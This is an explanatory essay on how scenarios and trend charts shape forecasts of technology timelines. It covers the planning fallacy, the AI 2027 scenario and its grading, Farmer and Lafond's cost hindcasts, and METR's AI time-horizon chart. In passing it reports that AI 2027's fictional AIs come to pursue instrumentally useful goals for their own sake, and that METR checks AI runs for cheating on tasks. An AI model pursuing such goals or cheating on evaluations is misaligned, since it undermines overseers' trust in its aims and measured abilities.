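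Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried a bet that did not mention probability. Students saw a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence of colours that would win if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never win without the shorter one winning too. According to Yudkowsky, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, probably because its mix of colours looked more like the die. Some of the students were betting for real money. When a new group of 88 students saw an argument for each sequence, 76 percent recognised the correct argument. This makes misreading an unlikely explanation for the dice result. The forecasters may still have misread their question, but a reader who confuses the two questions about Poland will also make too high an estimate.

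Another objection is that scenarios often aren't meant as exact predictions. A second commenter writes that they usually mean "something like this will happen", and gives the example of *Frankenstein*, which warns about reckless experiments without predicting a particular monster. An earthquake drill is useful even if the real earthquake strikes on a different day. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason they give is that a plan succeeds through a single chain of likely steps, which makes a good story, but can fail in many ways, each unlikely and hard to picture.

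### The planning fallacy

People are especially prone to this neglect of failure when they tell dated stories about their own work. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

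The promoters of large buildings may give early dates deliberately, to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the same error in students, who had little to gain from it. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could, the students said 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

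Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so their estimates were still informative about the order in which they would finish, even though they were poor at predicting the actual day.

Buehler and colleagues explain the error by distinguishing what psychologists call the inside view and the outside view. Someone taking the inside view works out step by step how this particular project will go, while someone taking the outside view asks how long similar projects have taken. When they recorded students thinking aloud about a coming assignment, 74 percent of the students' thoughts were about the future and 7 percent were about past experience. Only 3 percent were about things that might go wrong.

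In a further experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a short computer assignment. One group only made a prediction. Another first recalled how early or late they had finished past assignments. A third recalled this and then described how the new assignment could follow the same pattern.

| Preparation | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
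|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and connected them to the new one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past had little effect on the students' predictions until they connected it with the task in front of them. Making that connection removed their bias toward early dates, so their predictions were too late about as often as too early, but they were still wrong by just as much as before.

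The essay *Planning Fallacy* more confidently advises people to ask how long similar projects took, ignore everything special about their own, and accept the long answer as true. The students' results don't support such strict advice. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and if they had all predicted that they would do so again, they would have been much too pessimistic on average.

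The outside view is also harder to apply to inventions, because nobody can be sure which past projects are similar. The 1903 editorial on flying machines took a kind of outside view, but it used the evolution of birds, which was a terrible comparison.

Buehler and colleagues' last study may help explain such errors. They asked observers to predict when other students would finish the computer assignment. The observers paid more attention to past performance than the students did, and they overestimated the time. If inventors and commentators differ in the same way, companies would tend to predict dates that are too early for their own products, and outsiders dates that are too late. However, the study did not look at inventions, and developing an aeroplane is very different from finishing a student assignment.

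### Stories as a way of deciding

All these experiments treat probability as the standard and the story as a source of error. In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett question whether this standard is always available. They examine decisions under radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. They count technological innovation among the causes of such uncertainty because it depends on the insights and luck of individuals. They also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that nobody could have discussed the probability of inventing the wheel before the wheel was invented.

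According to the theory, people in this position choose a story that feels like the right explanation of what they know. They use it to imagine the outcome of each choice, then act on how those outcomes make them feel. One example is the head of a toaster company deciding whether to make blenders. She can imagine the blenders doing well if she thinks of her company as innovative, but she imagines them failing if she thinks of it as set in its ways. The story also helps her persuade colleagues and keep going during the years before she learns whether she was right.

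Many technology timelines work this way. A founder who says "robots in every home by 2032" is recruiting engineers and investors and giving them a reason to stay, which a probability distribution over possible dates would do badly. But a story can commit people to a plan without being accurate about when the plan will succeed. In the theory, feelings are also central to the choice. If repeated imagining makes emotional futures seem more plausible, as Szpunar and Schacter found, people may come to expect a future partly because they want it or fear it.

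The conjunction rule also applies under radical uncertainty. Tversky and Kahneman note that it holds in several alternative theories of belief that don't use ordinary probabilities. Someone who refuses to put a number on the chance of household robots by 2032 can still see that "household robots by 2032, made in Japan" is no more likely than "household robots by 2032".

Most timelines also concern events that somebody has already described, such as a robot that can clear a table. People can give probabilities for these events and later score those forecasts, as the forecasting studies did. They can't do this for steps that nobody has thought of yet, just as nobody could have predicted the wheel before conceiving of it.

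### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is a dated story on a large scale. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through 2025 and 2026 and gives figures for its revenue, computing power and research speed. During 2027, the company's AI systems advance from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at everything.

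The authors did not believe that events would unfold exactly like this. Co-author Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose what they thought most likely on the broad questions, then had to fill in details they considered unlikely. For example, the AIs in the story come to want things for their own sake that would help with almost any goal, an outcome Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He did not expect the title's date to be right either. The AI Futures Project gives his median forecast for AGI at the time of publication as 2031.

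Many readers took the date much more literally. The magazine *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The project complained that *Inc*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied its authors were confident about the year, although the scenario had emphasised their uncertainty several times. The project later added a paragraph about this uncertainty to the foreword.

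The headlines left out the uncertainty, but that doesn't show that the details made people believe the date, because a bare "AGI in 2027" might have produced the same headlines. To find out, someone would have to give the full story to some readers and only the probabilities to others, then ask both groups how likely they think AGI is by the end of 2027.

Some readers also had a better reason than its vividness to take the scenario seriously. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. That is evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well, though one success that people noticed afterwards is a small sample.

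The details gave both critics and the authors something to check. A blogger known as titotal criticized a graph that the authors had shared, and they agreed that it did not represent their forecasting model well. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which they concluded that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

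A slower pace delays later dates more than earlier ones. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, so events set at the start of 2027 would happen at the end of that year. Events set at the end of 2027 would move to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

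The story's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults, the best score in the story rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company's value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The prediction of how much AI speeds up software research scored badly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's start. As a result, the level at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start.

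The overall percentage depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaged the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. They preferred the lower figure they got from averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought told them less about AI progress. They also judged most of the story's descriptions of events to be on pace, although they admitted that a long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they wrote it.

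*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks late rather than months. The two results are closer than they sound, because a development that takes five months instead of four is moving at 80 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continues, the delay can exceed a year by the end of a long story.

The grading of *AI 2027* also mentions a survey in which people forecast AI progress in 2025 with numbers and no story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Like *AI 2027*, the respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting a best score of 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual best was 81. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by more than *AI 2027* did, as the real total was about twice their forecast.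 This suggests that writing a story did not cause the errors in *AI 2027* on these points. However, the respondents may have shared many of its assumptions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the story.

By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The project calculated that at 75 percent of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. It also made explicit that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

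Kokotajlo writes down a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether reality is roughly following it, and then adjusts his forecast for the difference in speed. The specific details in *AI 2027* make the scenario improbable as a whole, but they also make its errors visible. A vague prediction would be more likely to come true, but he could not use it to measure progress in this way.

The method depends on events staying close to the story, and some have not. In the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. In August 2026, the authors wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened, and called the section "more of a miss". Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of detail in *Burdensome Details*, where he imagined a futurist describing an arms race that begins when China rejects a treaty,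 and asked how the futurist could know it would be China.

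## What a rising chart can and cannot show

A forecaster can also get a date without a story, by extending the line on a chart to the level she thinks the technology needs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work through such a case. In 2013 a solar module, the panel without its mounting or wiring, cost $0.82 for each watt it could generate in full sunlight, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980. If a rival technology cost a third as much and its price stayed flat, the modules would match that price after 11 years, in 2024, because the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and the logarithm of the module price falls by about 0.10 a year.

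Extending a rising chart to a chosen level predicts when a technology will arrive only if the vertical axis measures what people care about, the trend continues, and reaching that level is enough for the technology to arrive. Each of these premises can fail while the other two hold.

### The axis, the trend and the level

Farmer and Lafond's data include the price of television sets, which is a poor measure of progress because the sets also improved dramatically. Buyers gained more than the falling price shows. Making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer raised the cost of their electricity, and on a chart of cost alone, that looks like a step backwards. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for quality but found that it would take too much work, and excluding every questionable series would have left them with little data.

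Coal plants also show how a trend can stop. They became considerably cheaper to build during the twentieth century, until costs began to rise in about 1980. An engineer who extended the trend in 1975 would have been wrong about the following decades, even though construction cost was the right thing to measure. The price of coal itself never had a lasting trend. Over 150 years, it moved up and down by a factor of about three, after inflation, and ended close to its 1890 level, although a chart of selected twenty-year periods could have shown a convincing slope.

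Even if solar modules reach a rival technology's price in the year a chart predicts, solar electricity may not become the cheaper choice. A solar plant also needs mounting, wiring and installation, whose costs have fallen more slowly than the price of modules. Once solar supplies a large share of a country's electricity, the cost of storing it for the night also matters. Similarly, a chart of engine power could have helped an engineer in 1900 estimate when an aeroplane would be able to leave the ground, but not when a pilot would be able to steer it.

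### How far off a trend line usually is

Researchers can test many technologies at once to see whether their trends continue. Farmer and Lafond collected cost or price records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they started from past years, used the five preceding yearly changes to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

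Their model is a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average change per year, which was about −0.10 for solar modules. The term nₜ is the random shock in year t, and K is the standard deviation of these shocks, a measure of their typical size.

If costs follow a random walk, nothing pulls them back to the trend after a bad year, although a straight line drawn through the points suggests otherwise. If a shortage makes modules 15 percent more expensive than expected this year, next year's fall starts from that higher price, and all later prices are 15 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

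Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by starting from the latest cost and continuing the average past change. That average depends only on the first and last data points, because the ups and downs between them cancel out. The points in the middle only help to show how large the shocks are, though they can make a chart look authoritative.

Suppose that a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The variance of her error, measured in the logarithm of the cost, is

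K²(τ + τ²/m)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the error has two sources. The term τ comes from new shocks that accumulate before the forecast date. The term τ²/m comes from the slope, which the forecaster estimates from only m noisy changes. A small error in the slope moves the forecast further off each year.

If K is 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and the data cover ten past yearly changes, a ten-year forecast has a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.45. The square root is 0.67, and e to the power of 0.67 is about 2, so the true cost will typically be about half or double the forecast. If the cost falls by 10 percent a year, that error equals nearly seven years of progress. The table gives the same calculation for other forecast spans.

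| Years ahead (τ) | Contribution of new shocks (τ) | Contribution of the uncertain slope (τ²/m) | Typical error in cost | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | factor of 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | factor of 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | factor of 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | factor of 3.2 | 11.6 |

These errors arise even though the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes. A longer record makes the slope more certain but does not reduce the uncertainty from future shocks. Even with unlimited past data, the ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 1.6.

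The hindcasts' squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. They added a parameter θ for the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next, and θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well. In the ten-year example, this raises the typical error from a factor of 2 to about 2.4, or nearly nine years of progress.

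The value of 0.63 is partly a correction factor. When Farmer and Lafond averaged estimates from individual technologies, they got only about 0.25, and they admit that their records are too short to show whether the model is right in detail. They also excluded technologies that had failed to improve over their whole record, such as nuclear electricity. A real forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to exclude. Most of the 53 that remained were industrial chemicals, and technologies that never reached the market were missing because they had no price to record. Even in this favourable sample, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about 11 years ahead, though few records were long enough to test that.

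A steep trend makes it easier to predict a date. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. When the simple formula, again with ten yearly changes, is used to forecast transistor costs ten years ahead, the typical error is nearly a factor of 3, larger than for solar modules. But transistors improved so fast that this error amounts to only about two years of progress. This may be one reason forecasts about computing scored so well in the studies of past predictions.

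In the solar example, the lines cross in 2024, but that year is a median, and there is a substantial chance that modules become cheaper than the rival ten or more years later. Suppose the rival's price never moves and the forecaster uses θ = 0.63 and 33 yearly changes in module prices, as Farmer and Lafond did. Under the formula, the chance that modules are cheaper than the rival is then about 10 percent in 2018, 50 percent in 2024 and 78 percent in 2033.

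### Exponentials and S-curves

The random walk has no ceiling, but Schonger and Sele (2021), who study how people misjudge exponential growth, note that such growth usually takes place within some limited capacity. A logistic curve may therefore fit the long run better. It is shaped like a stretched S. It starts out almost exactly like an exponential, then slows and levels off below its ceiling. Its growth rate is r(1 − y/L), where r is the rate without a ceiling, y the current level and L the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of r.

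Suppose a measure of performance starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. It might have no ceiling, a ceiling of 10,000 or a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 5 the curves differ by about 3 percent, much less than an ordinary yearly shock of 15 percent, so a forecaster cannot tell from the first five years of data which curve the technology is following. But if the technology needs a level of 5,000, it gets there after a little over 12 years with no ceiling, after a little over 13 with the higher ceiling, and never with the lower one. A forecast that assumes no ceiling could therefore be accurate, slightly early, or wrong that the technology will arrive at all.

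Evidence about the ceiling has to come from outside the chart, often from physics or engineering. A typical coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so even a spectacular improvement would only halve the fuel it needs. Farmer and Lafond calculate that solar modules improve by the same factor in about 7.5 years.

Every exponential trend almost certainly flattens in the end, and sceptics sometimes say so in reply to a rising chart. This objection helps with a timeline only if it includes some estimate of where the ceiling is. It would have been just as true of transistors in 1975, when decades of growth lay ahead.

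### Why some trends last

Steady progress can come from a loop in which lower prices lead to more production, which lowers prices further. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in aeroplane manufacturing that later researchers found in many other products. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost per unit falls by about the same percentage. Economists call this an experience curve.

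Lafond and colleagues tested experience curves on 51 products and technologies and found that the curves forecast about as well as a simple time trend. Total production of most of the products had grown at a steady rate, so the two methods gave the same forecast. The forecasts differ when the growth of production changes. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent and that production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by about 11 percent a year. If demand weakens and a doubling takes four years, the cost falls by only about 5 percent a year, even though engineers learn as much from each unit as before.

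Experience may not be what causes the savings. Lower prices increase demand, so falling costs may instead be causing the rise in production. Lafond and colleagues cite other researchers who found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They also mention the argument that companies spend more on research when they expect to produce more. If so, expecting the trend to continue helps it continue.

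Moore's law is the best-known example of such a belief. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps with target dates for making components smaller. Making a new generation of chips takes machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and none of them gains much by being ready years before the others. The roadmaps gave these companies a common schedule. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too.

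Extending the line for transistors therefore partly meant predicting whether an industry would carry out its own plan. The number of transistors went on growing, but processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, largely because faster chips ran too hot. Someone using Moore's law to predict clock speeds would have been wrong even though the trend in transistors continued.

People have a reason to stop a trend that alarms them. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out that population growth was then near its peak and has since fallen by more than half, while new farming technologies greatly increased harvests. The post argues that countermeasures and adaptations often slow a dangerous trend before catastrophe, though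 not always by enough. So a forecaster who extends a line should find out who benefits if the trend continues, and whether the people it would harm can change it.

### How people read charts

Experiments have mostly found that people don't extend rising charts steeply enough, which is evidence against the idea that such charts make people expect too much progress. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series and asked them to predict a later value. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct answer. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper on the same error, people typically behaved as though the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. For something that doubles every year, a fifth of the exponent means growth of only 15 percent a year. After five years the true value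 has risen 32-fold, but such a person expects it to have only doubled. As the title indicates, showing people more data points did not help.

People make the same error when they recall growth they have just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their answers formed almost a straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

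*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people's errors in judging exponential series were considerably smaller when the numbers or graphs went down instead of up. Readers may therefore judge a chart of falling costs more accurately than a chart of rising performance, even when both describe the same progress.

People also expect less change than a trend implies in other settings, whether the trend is rising or falling. Forecasting researchers call this trend damping. It may be sensible, since many exponential trends in everyday life are the early part of an S-curve.

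How well people extend a trend depends greatly on the chart's axis. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether such an axis helps people predict exponential growth. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Some charts had an ordinary linear axis and others a logarithmic one, which the volunteers had first learned to read. The axis ended at either 1,000 or 10,000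 cases.

The volunteers underestimated most when the axis was linear and ended at 10,000, which made the early growth look nearly flat. Their estimates from logarithmic charts were much more accurate overall, and close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics. But at the higher growth rates, their estimates from a linear chart that ended at 1,000 were about as accurate as those from the logarithmic charts.

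Charts of technological progress often have logarithmic axes, including the chart that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to show the length of tasks AI can complete. Readers tend to underestimate future growth, and a logarithmic axis corrects for this. The correction makes their forecasts more accurate if growth continues, but leads them to expect too much if growth is close to its limit. The line looks equally straight in both cases until growth begins to slow.

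Studies disagree on whether a chart makes people believe a claim just by being there. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that more people believed a drug worked when the text came with a simple bar chart, although the chart only repeated the text's numbers. Tal and Wansink thought the chart persuaded people by looking scientific. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen) repeated the experiment four times, with 623 participants in all, and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little.

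Neither pair of researchers showed people a trend or asked them for a date, so a rising line might still persuade in a way that two bars do not. A distorted axis can also mislead readers. Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four ways of correcting the impression left by bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. Showing readers an accurate version of the chart worked best, but part of the benefit was gone a week later.

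These experiments make it unlikely that ordinary readers become too optimistic by overestimating the growth in a curve. If charts do lead to overconfident timelines, the more likely cause is that people extend the line correctly on a logarithmic axis and then treat the resulting year as settled. Participants in most of these experiments also guessed by eye, while a professional forecaster can calculate the next point exactly. Calculation removes the error in reading the curve, but it doesn't show whether the chosen level is enough.

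### Solar power and the cost of doubting a chart

With solar power, doubting the rising chart was a bigger mistake than trusting it. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030, or about 12 percent a year. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The IEA calls such projections scenarios based on assumed policies, not forecasts, but anyone who planned around this one would have expected far too little solar power.

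Farmer and Lafond noticed similar caution in a later IEA scenario. Even though the scenario assumed high growth in renewable energy, it had solar panels generating 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. At its past growth rate, solar energy would have reached 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027.

The method predicted prices better than assuming that progress was about to stop. For 2024, it gives a median module price of about $0.27 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent interval from roughly $0.06 to $1.28. Wholesale prices that year were roughly $0.10, so the trend line was too pessimistic, but the result fell within the interval. The interval is also so wide that its upper end is above the 2013 price, which means the forecast didn't rule out a price rise.

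Relying on experts instead of charts would not have been safer. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Here too, people would have done better to give more weight to the record, in which costs had tended to rise. Even a forecast of constant costs would have been optimistic.

But the projection that solar power would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027 shows how badly a trend line can fail for the same technology. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the projection will miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond were more cautious about this projection than about their price forecast. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth, and they had no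 good estimate of how large the error might be.

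## A chart under test: METR's time horizons

The best-known rising chart in AI comes from METR, a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Each point is an AI system, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on a logarithmic vertical axis. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says researchers and investors search the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, while AI companies compete for the highest score.

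METR also used the line to forecast, in March 2025, that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Like any forecast from a chart, this one is reliable only if the measure, the trend and the chosen threshold are sound, and critics have attacked all three.

### How METR builds the chart

METR first measures how long its 228 tasks take people. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. A program scores the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it counts the task as two hours long.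 About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating. To summarise the results, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

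Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the chance that the AI system succeeds. α reflects the system's general ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points determine the system's whole curve, which gives it a 71 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and still a 33 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one.

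Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the method.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, although people often mistake it for how long an AI system can work by itself. The system usually finishes several times faster than a person would. At a 50 percent horizon, the system's chance of success still varies widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI system, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if the system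 had an even chance on every task.

### The readings so far

METR has changed its measurements twice. Early in 2026 it replaced its original set of about 170 tasks with the current 228, and on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Most of the corrected values in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | Published |
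|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | after the correction |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | after the correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | before, on the original tasks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | after the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | before, on the original tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | after the correction |
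| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | after the correction |

GPT-5 appears twice, and its horizon rose by about a third although the system had not changed. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that its tasks did not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the chart, which METR published in November 2026. The new version adds some more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports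 that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are second-hand, so the one-week figure is less certain than those in the table.

### From the line to a date

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. A time horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times to reach that length. How long that would take depends on which part of the chart a forecaster uses to measure the doubling time.

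| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Days from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 fit to systems since 2024 | about 300 | early 2027 |
| 129 days | systems since 2023 | about 440 | mid-2027 |
| 188 days | all systems since 2019 | about 640 | early 2028 |
| 207 days | roughly the seven months of METR's original paper | about 700 | March 2028 |

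The two middle rates are METR's own, as quoted by Poleg, a writer who tracks the chart on his website. All four rates describe the same upward trend, but they lead to dates more than a year apart. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original pace. Recent systems are a better guide if progress has really sped up, but there are fewer of them, so a slope fitted to them is less certain.

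METR's original forecast used the slower rate and had AI systems reaching a time horizon of one working month in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra really had a horizon of about 40 hours when it appeared in September 2026, only two more doublings remain. AI systems would reach one working month in spring 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and before the end of that year even at 207 days per doubling. The forecast date may therefore be about three years too late.

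The line may also bend upwards. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, discusses this possibility in his January 2026 list of the method's limits, written for METR. An AI system that could do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially to reach that point. The AI Futures Project includes such an acceleration in its forecasts. Kwa notes that there is little data on how strong it should be, and that changing this setting can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

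### Half the time is not reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, he argues that unreliability is the main problem with today's AI, and that a chart of 50 percent success doesn't show whether AI performs reliably.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For Claude Opus 4.5, it falls from nearly five hours at 50 percent success to 27 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the same curve to 95 percent gives about two minutes, but that figure is only what the formula implies, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the middle and the ends separately. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with well under 1 percent of them faulty. Otherwise,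 the faulty tasks alone could keep every system below 99 percent.

METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, a stricter standard delays when AI systems reach a given horizon but does not rule it out. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50 percent horizon, a delay of about ten months if horizons double every 89 days and nearly two years if they double every 207 days. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm this, and Kwa accepts that some work is worth automating only if the AI system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

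### What the tasks leave out

METR uses only tasks that a program can score, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences from ordinary work that METR itself had pointed out: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

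METR accepts much of this criticism. Kwa's list also includes the following limits:

- Estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and recent ones are worse. For Claude Opus 4.5 the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts one system's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
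- The tasks need no background knowledge of a project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might be much faster.
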